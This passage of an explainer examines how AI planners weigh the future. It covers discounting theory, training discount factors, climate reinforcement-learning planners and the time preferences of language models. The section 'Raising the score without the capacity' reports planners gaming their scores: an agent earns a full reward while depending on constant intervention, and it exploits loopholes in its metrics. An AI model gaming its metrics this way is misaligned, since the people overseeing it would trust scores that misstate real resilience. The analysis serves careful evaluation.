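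Low values of μ bring back the original problem. Suppose preferences never change and the shared discount factor is 0.9. If μ is above 0.9, the city has one year of low bills and then repairs its network. If μ is between 0.6 and 0.9, it waits at least two years before starting repairs, and if μ is 0.6 or below, it never starts.

### The discount factor that the theorem leaves open

These thresholds depend on the shared discount factor, which Pitis's theorem does not determine. The factor does not affect a fully consistent planner's plan, because dividing all the old weights by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. Once the planner mixes old weights with new ones, their absolute size matters too. With μ at 0.5, the city in the example never repairs its network if the shared factor is 0.9, but begins repairs in the third year if the factor is 0.5.

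Pitis mentions several ways to set the shared factor. A designer could use the highest individual factor, which is 0.9 here, or rescale the weights every year so that they add up to 1, in which case the shared factor starts at 0.7 and rises towards 0.9. A third method is to ask how someone would compare different histories without knowing which one they would live through. Pitis calls the choice "a normative question", leaves it unanswered, and warns researchers against accepting a solution only because it seems to work. An engineer who tries several values and keeps the one that produces the most sensible-looking plan is still deciding, probably without disclosing it, how much earlier residents' wishes should count relative to later residents' wishes.

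### Giving up a condition, or the disagreement

Someone who dislikes changing weights can instead reject Pareto indifference, one of the theorem's conditions. This condition is less compelling if the sum includes only groups alive today. Those groups may all be indifferent between two plans that differ only in year 200, but a planner that cares about the people living then has good reason to rank one plan above the other.

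Rejecting expected utility helps less if the designer wants an ordinary reward. A council might want the planner to maximize whichever objective is doing worst, or to satisfy objectives in strict order of priority. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), by Skalse and Abate, proves that no single Markovian reward can express goals like these, except in a few degenerate cases.

A planner could also impose one discount rate on everybody. Pitis notes that the impossibility disappears if there is an ideal time preference, as there are objective probabilities. Ramsey would have said the ideal rate is zero. Using an ideal rate means overriding what people say they want, but a planner already does this when it uses engineers' estimates of drought risk in place of residents' mistaken beliefs. The comparison is weak, though, because evidence can show that a belief about droughts is wrong,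 and nobody has a similar test for a discount rate.

A common rate can also have surprising results. Suppose the designer of the water planner wants to protect the network and gives both groups the patient factor of 0.9. Low bills every year are then worth 5.00 and repairs every year 3.00, so the city never repairs its pipes. The network group got its way before only because it was more patient than the other group, and the common rate removes that advantage. This is the right result if low bills really are worth more than repairs in every year. If it seems wrong, the figure of 0.3 probably leaves out some of the benefits of repairs, and the designer should correct it before arguing about the rate.

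Other methods accept the disagreement and look for a decision that is robust to it. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes a rule by the economists Chambers and Echenique that judges a plan by the most pessimistic discount function anyone in the group holds. The water reserve's costs come before its benefits, so the most pessimistic rate is the highest one. A planner choosing between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's would use Nordhaus's and not build the reserve, which protects people today from wasting money but does not help people in year 50.

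### Leaving each generation free

The remaining condition is dynamic consistency, which a society can give up by letting each generation choose for itself, roughly as governments do. *Discounting by committee* (Millner and Heal, 2018) models a series of committees that share a public fund and whose members disagree about pure time preference. Each committee controls spending only at its own moment and knows that later committees will also decide for themselves.

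If each committee adds up its members' preferences, it will want to satisfy the impatient members now and the patient members later. The next committee will want the same, so the patient members' turn never comes. Every committee considers this result worse than other plans the fund could support, but none can bind its successors.

Majority voting on each period's spending can do better. The committee then follows the median member's plan, which most members always prefer to the result of adding up preferences. Millner and Heal use the economists' answers that Drupp and colleagues collected, and weight them so that all members count equally when spending is constant. With η at 1, a committee that adds up preferences behaves like a single planner with a pure time preference of 1.15%, the mean answer. A committee that votes behaves like one with 0.53%, the median. A fund of 1,000 million would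 spend 11.5 million in the first year if the committee added up preferences and 5.3 million if it voted. If the fund earned 2% a year, after 50 years it would hold about 1,530 million under adding up and 2,090 million under voting.

This argument for voting requires members to agree on η. When η is above 1 and the fund earns a high return, adding up preferences can score higher than voting by the committees' own measure. Members also have to vote on one period at a time. Jackson and Yariv show that votes on whole plans can cycle, with a majority preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

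A council that can rewrite an AI planner faces the same temptation every year as the committees did, even though the program would bind later councils if it were left running. *Discounting under Disagreement* (Heal and Millner, 2013) suggests a partial safeguard. It finds that a planner's compromise plan, though inconsistent over time, is *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that later proposals to change it would fail if they needed everybody's consent. In the water example, another year of low bills would always make the network group worse off, so requiring unanimity would keep the repairs on schedule. But it would also let a single group block a change that almost all later residents wanted. A council could reduce that danger by requiring a large majority instead, or by requiring unanimity only for postponing work it has already promised.

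## Does a trained planner act on the weight it was given?

A rule that stops a council from postponing promised repairs works only if the program schedules them. All six positions on the objective have the same dependence. People can argue about a discount rate, learn it from residents or write it into a mandate, but it matters only if it governs what the program does. A program that solves a small Markov decision process exactly will act on the rate it is given. With a trained planner, an engineer may have changed the rate to make training work, or training may have produced behaviour that doesn't match it. A language model may never have had an explicit rate.

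### Discount factors chosen for training

In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) compare how biologists, economists and AI researchers treat delay. They confirm that designers in reinforcement learning mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience. If a program with a factor of 0.99 decides once a day, a reward a year away keeps about 2.6% of its weight. To match a yearly discount rate of 3%, the daily factor has to be about 0.99992.

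The *effective horizon* of a discount factor γ is the sum of the weights it gives to each step, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A factor of 0.99 therefore gives the future the same total weight as counting 100 steps in full and ignoring the rest.

| Daily factor | Weight after a year | Equivalent yearly rate | Effective horizon | Rounds needed to remove 99% of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.6% | 3,800% | 100 days | 460 |
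| 0.999 | 69% | 44% | 2.7 years | 4,600 |
| 0.99992 | 97% | 3% | 34 years | 57,000 |

The last column shows one reason engineers avoid factors close to 1. Many programs learn the value of a state by correcting their estimate with the estimate for the next state. In the simplest version, each round of corrections is guaranteed only to reduce the remaining error to γ times its previous size, so a factor near 1 can require very many rounds.

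Random variation makes training harder still, because a program that learns by trial and error has to detect the effect of one action among all the chance events that follow it. If each day's reward varies independently by the same amount, the discounted total varies about 11 times as much with a discount factor of 0.99992 as with 0.99, so the program needs roughly 120 times as many trials to detect the same effect. An engineer whose program fails to learn at 0.99992 has good reason to try 0.99. Training may then succeed, but with an objective that gives almost no weight to rewards a year away.

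Longer steps avoid much of this problem. If the planner decides once a year what to build, an effective horizon of 34 years is only 34 steps. A separate program can run the pumps day to day and be rewarded for the water left in storage so that it doesn't drain the reserve.

The discount factor can also have different meanings. Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to three origins: impatience, the risk of never collecting the reward, and changes, such as economic growth, in the standard by which people value it. Reinforcement learning researchers often interpret the factor as the chance that the task continues after each step. Under that interpretation, a daily factor of 0.99 implies a 97% chance that the city's water system ceases to exist within a year.

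The rule is to wait while the reward's proportional growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and to act when the two are equal. Suppose an empty aquifer refills by the same amount every day, and the city will draw it down once. After t days, the stored water is growing at a rate of 1/t per day. The best time to draw it down is after about 100 days with a daily discount factor of 0.99, and after 34 years with a factor of 0.99992. A refill that tailed off early would also shorten the wait, so a planner's waiting time, like a resident's choices, isn't enough to determine its discount rate.

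### What trained climate planners have learned

An early trained planner shows how much also depends on the reward. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues trained a program to manage two simplified models of the climate and the economy. The smaller model tracks carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge about renewable energy. At each step the program can halve the economy's basic growth rate, support renewables through taxes or subsidies, do both, or neither. It must keep carbon below one boundary and output above another.

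The experiments used two rewards. The *survival reward* gives 1 for every step inside the boundaries and 0 outside them. The *boundary distance reward* increases as the system moves further from the boundaries. With the distance reward, the fully trained program always reached a future in which renewables take over, the excess carbon disappears and management can stop. Getting there required slowing growth for a time, then supporting only renewables.

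With the survival reward, the program sometimes reached the same future. In other runs it settled near the boundary, in an economy that runs on fossil fuels and has lost its knowledge of renewables. There it had to keep intervening to stay inside the boundaries, and it could no longer reach the future in which management can stop. Both futures earn a reward of 1 at every step, so their discounted returns are equal at any discount factor.

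Strnad and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.96 in both models after testing which settings helped the program learn. At that value, the weight on a reward halves every 17 steps, and leaving the boundaries after 100 steps lowers the score by only 1.7% of the highest possible score. This may help explain why, partway through training in the larger model, the program often did nothing between years 20 and 60 and then crossed the carbon boundary after year 100. It learned to act earlier only after many more rounds of practice.

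With further training, the program's success rate fell again. Strnad and colleagues suspect that its store of past experience had filled with data from later years, pushing out the early decisions that mattered most. The reward and discount factor stayed the same throughout, yet the policy depended on when training stopped.

Recent planners use more detailed models, but their results still depend heavily on the horizon the designer chooses. *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that set a global carbon price every five years from 2025 to 2060, and scores them without discounting but only up to 2060. In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trained agents can invest in a stock of prevention that reduces climate damage and decays over time, which resembles treating resilience as a stock with a price. The agents plan to 2050, and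 the designers add 15 more years of simulated damage so that protection built late still earns some reward. Neither planner would give any weight to a water failure 50 years from now, in 2076.

Readers can also misinterpret the weights in a score if they don't see the formulas. Zhang and colleagues give climate a weight of 0.40 and cost a weight of 0.30, which looks like a mild preference for the climate. But the climate term is the square of the warming above 1.5°C, and the cost term is ten times the revenue from the carbon price as a share of economic output. Half a degree of excess warming therefore counts the same as carbon revenue of 3.3% of output. A council would need to know that trade-off before approving the weights.

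When several planners interact, the outcome also depends on the rules they negotiate under, even if their weights are well understood. Rawat describes RICE-N, a climate and economy model in which each region of the world is a trained program that sets its own savings, emission cuts and tariffs. The same economy produced materially different results depending on whether the regions negotiated in pairs or through a climate club. A club that enforced its rules with border tariffs could sustain itself in the cases tested.

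### Raising the score without the capacity

The survival reward is a crude resilience index because it counts a system as safe for as long as it stays inside the boundaries, whether or not it could cope without help. Strnad and colleagues' program earned the maximum reward while depending on constant intervention. If the managers of such an economy lost control for a few years, it could cross a boundary.

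The same program could only switch the support for renewables on or off. It got around this limit near the boundaries by alternating rapidly between the two, which had the effect of a smaller tax or subsidy. This does no harm in a simulation, but companies could hardly plan around a tax that kept appearing and vanishing, and the score would not reflect that problem.

The measures in GCAM-Gym have similar loopholes. If the carbon price is so high that emissions fall to zero, the revenue is zero too, and so is the measured cost, however much people paid to stop emitting. The equality score compares emissions per person across five regions, so it can improve when a low-emitting region pollutes more. Zhang and colleagues state that the first does not measure welfare and that the second does not show who bears the cost of a policy, but a program that searches for the highest score could still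 exploit both.

People have also exploited resilience measures. A bank's leverage is the ratio of its assets to its own capital, and a low ratio should mean the bank can absorb losses. Near the end of each quarter, Lehman Brothers used short-term deals to move assets off its balance sheet, then took them back soon after. Anton Valukas, the examiner in its bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that about $50 billion of these deals had cut Lehman's net leverage for the second quarter of 2008 from 13.9 to 12.1. The bank was no better able to absorb losses, and it collapsed that September.

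A water planner scored on days of storage could raise its score by filling its tanks just before each inspection. Measuring at random times would stop that trick, but a better test is whether people still get water when something goes wrong.

### The time preferences of language models

A city might instead ask a language model to compare plans. How the model weighs the present against the future depends on its training, not on a discount factor someone entered for this purpose. Researchers have to infer that weighting from the model's choices, as they do with people.

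In 2025, researchers offered OpenAI's GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they calculated the sum that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. The results fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size, although the researchers excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

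A planner that discounts like this could keep postponing the same repair, as a resident who discounts hyperbolically would. But the curve doesn't prove that the model is irrational, because its answers may partly reflect doubt about whether the money would arrive. Tannira and Bettencourt show that averaging over uncertain hazards also produces hyperbolic discounting.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience. The models' discounting parameter k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is a daily figure, as is usual for this questionnaire, a reward a year away keeps at least 35% of its weight for the models and about 17% for people. At the British standard discount rate of 3% a year, it would keep 97%. A model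 can therefore be several times more patient than people but still discount the future far too steeply to plan a water supply.

Even these figures may overstate how consistent the models' time preferences are. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the models reason step by step, a small model became more impatient and a larger one more patient. Under normal discounting, a model should become more willing to wait as the extra payment rises and the delay shrinks. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that most models' choices don't follow this pattern, including those of several models that reason before answering. A model that doesn't follow it has no single discount rate to compare with a mandate.

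Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a test that needs no discount rate. They offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, picked the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The best models can therefore follow a simple deadline, but some of the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

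### Whether instructions change the weight

Telling a model how much the future should count is the obvious remedy, but its effect can vary widely between models. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", then asked them to choose between a few cents soon and slightly more later. The discount factor could shift by at most 0.33 on their scale, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented.

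The two responsive models also became more patient when given the role of a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a national disaster. The second change is a worry for resilience because a model that drew up a careful plan in an ordinary year might abandon it once its instructions mentioned a drought, when the city most needs the plan.

These models are now old, and newer ones follow instructions better in general. But a model that forecasts better does not necessarily follow the weights it is given better. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that among GPT-4-generation models, the larger and more advanced ones answered questions about probabilities and facts more rationally, but their answers to questions about preferences were more human-like and less consistent. Telling a model to act as a rational investor helped only modestly.

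The most detailed evidence comes from three open models from 2026: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) described a set of priorities to each model in words and had it play three games with a scripted partner. They used its choices to estimate the weights it had acted on, allowing for mistakes, short-sighted planning and discounting of later rounds.

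A model instructed to value only the environment should act on an environmental weight of 1. The average estimated weight was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, 0.88 in a game about contributing to a common fund, and only 0.42 in a game where both players draw on a shared stock that can collapse permanently. The last game is the closest of the three to managing an aquifer. When Abels and colleagues used questionnaires instead of games, the same instruction produced a weight of 0.95, so a city that relied on a questionnaire would have missed the problem.

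Small differences between instructions also tended to disappear. Instructed weights of one third and one half on money led to average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games. The models did follow broad priorities, since the estimates rose and fell closely with the instructions overall. The games lasted five rounds at most, each instruction had only one wording, and the models received descriptions instead of numbers. Some of the gap between instructed and estimated weights may also come from the estimation method. A numerical mandate might work better, but someone would have to test it on the kind of decision the planner will make.

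Engineers can also try to change the preference inside the model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. A stronger version of the pattern damaged the model's writing. They could read the preference most accurately at layer 26, but changing it worked best several layers earlier. The method made long-term answers more likely, but it did not set a specific discount rate such as 3%.

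### Checking a planner against its mandate

The simplest check is to change the discount rate in the mandate and see whether the plan changes. Without the limit on the chance of failure, the city's planner should build one of the reserve's four stages at the standard rates and three at the social insurance rates. If it produces the same plan both times, the plan depends on something other than the discount rate. If the planner was trained at a fixed rate, the city has to repeat the training at each rate. It should also train several copies, because the results of Strnad and colleagues show that how well a single copy does can depend on when its training happened to stop.

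A tester can then measure the planner's implied discount rate by offering it a guaranteed benefit of 100 million in year 50 and finding the most it will pay today. At the mandate's rates, it should pay up to about 25 million. If it will pay no more than 10 million, it is discounting at 4.7% a year instead of 2.8%. The benefit has to be guaranteed and fixed, because doubts about the payment or expected changes in its value would look like discounting.

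Asking the planner about other dates helps find the cause. It should pay up to 74 million for the same benefit in year 10. If it does but will pay nothing for the benefit in year 50, its horizon is probably too short. If its answers change when the tester swaps the order of the options, correcting the discount rate won't help.

Neither check shows how the planner will respond to shocks it wasn't trained on. To test that, the city has to keep some shocks out of training, such as a chemical spill or the loss of a power line that serves two pumps, and then measure how much water people still receive when they occur. The tests should also include faulty information. Strnad and colleagues' program performed well with observations of only part of the system, but random errors in those observations sharply reduced its success in the larger model. The testers' own instruments can also be wrong. Zhang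 and colleagues report defects in the temperature readings that affect their results, so testers need to check a planner's score against a separate measure.

If the city uses a language model, it can avoid much of the difficulty by doing the weighing outside the model. In one GCAM-Gym system, a language model suggests ten carbon-price paths, and a conventional search program then looks for better ones using the stated score. The language model still influences where the search begins, and the score can still be a poor one, but anybody can recalculate the ranking. The language model brought no clear advantage, since a conventional search without one scored highest among the four systems with the same number of simulator runs. A water utility could likewise have a language model draft several reserve designs, add designs from its own engineers, and rank them all in a spreadsheet at the mandated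 rate.
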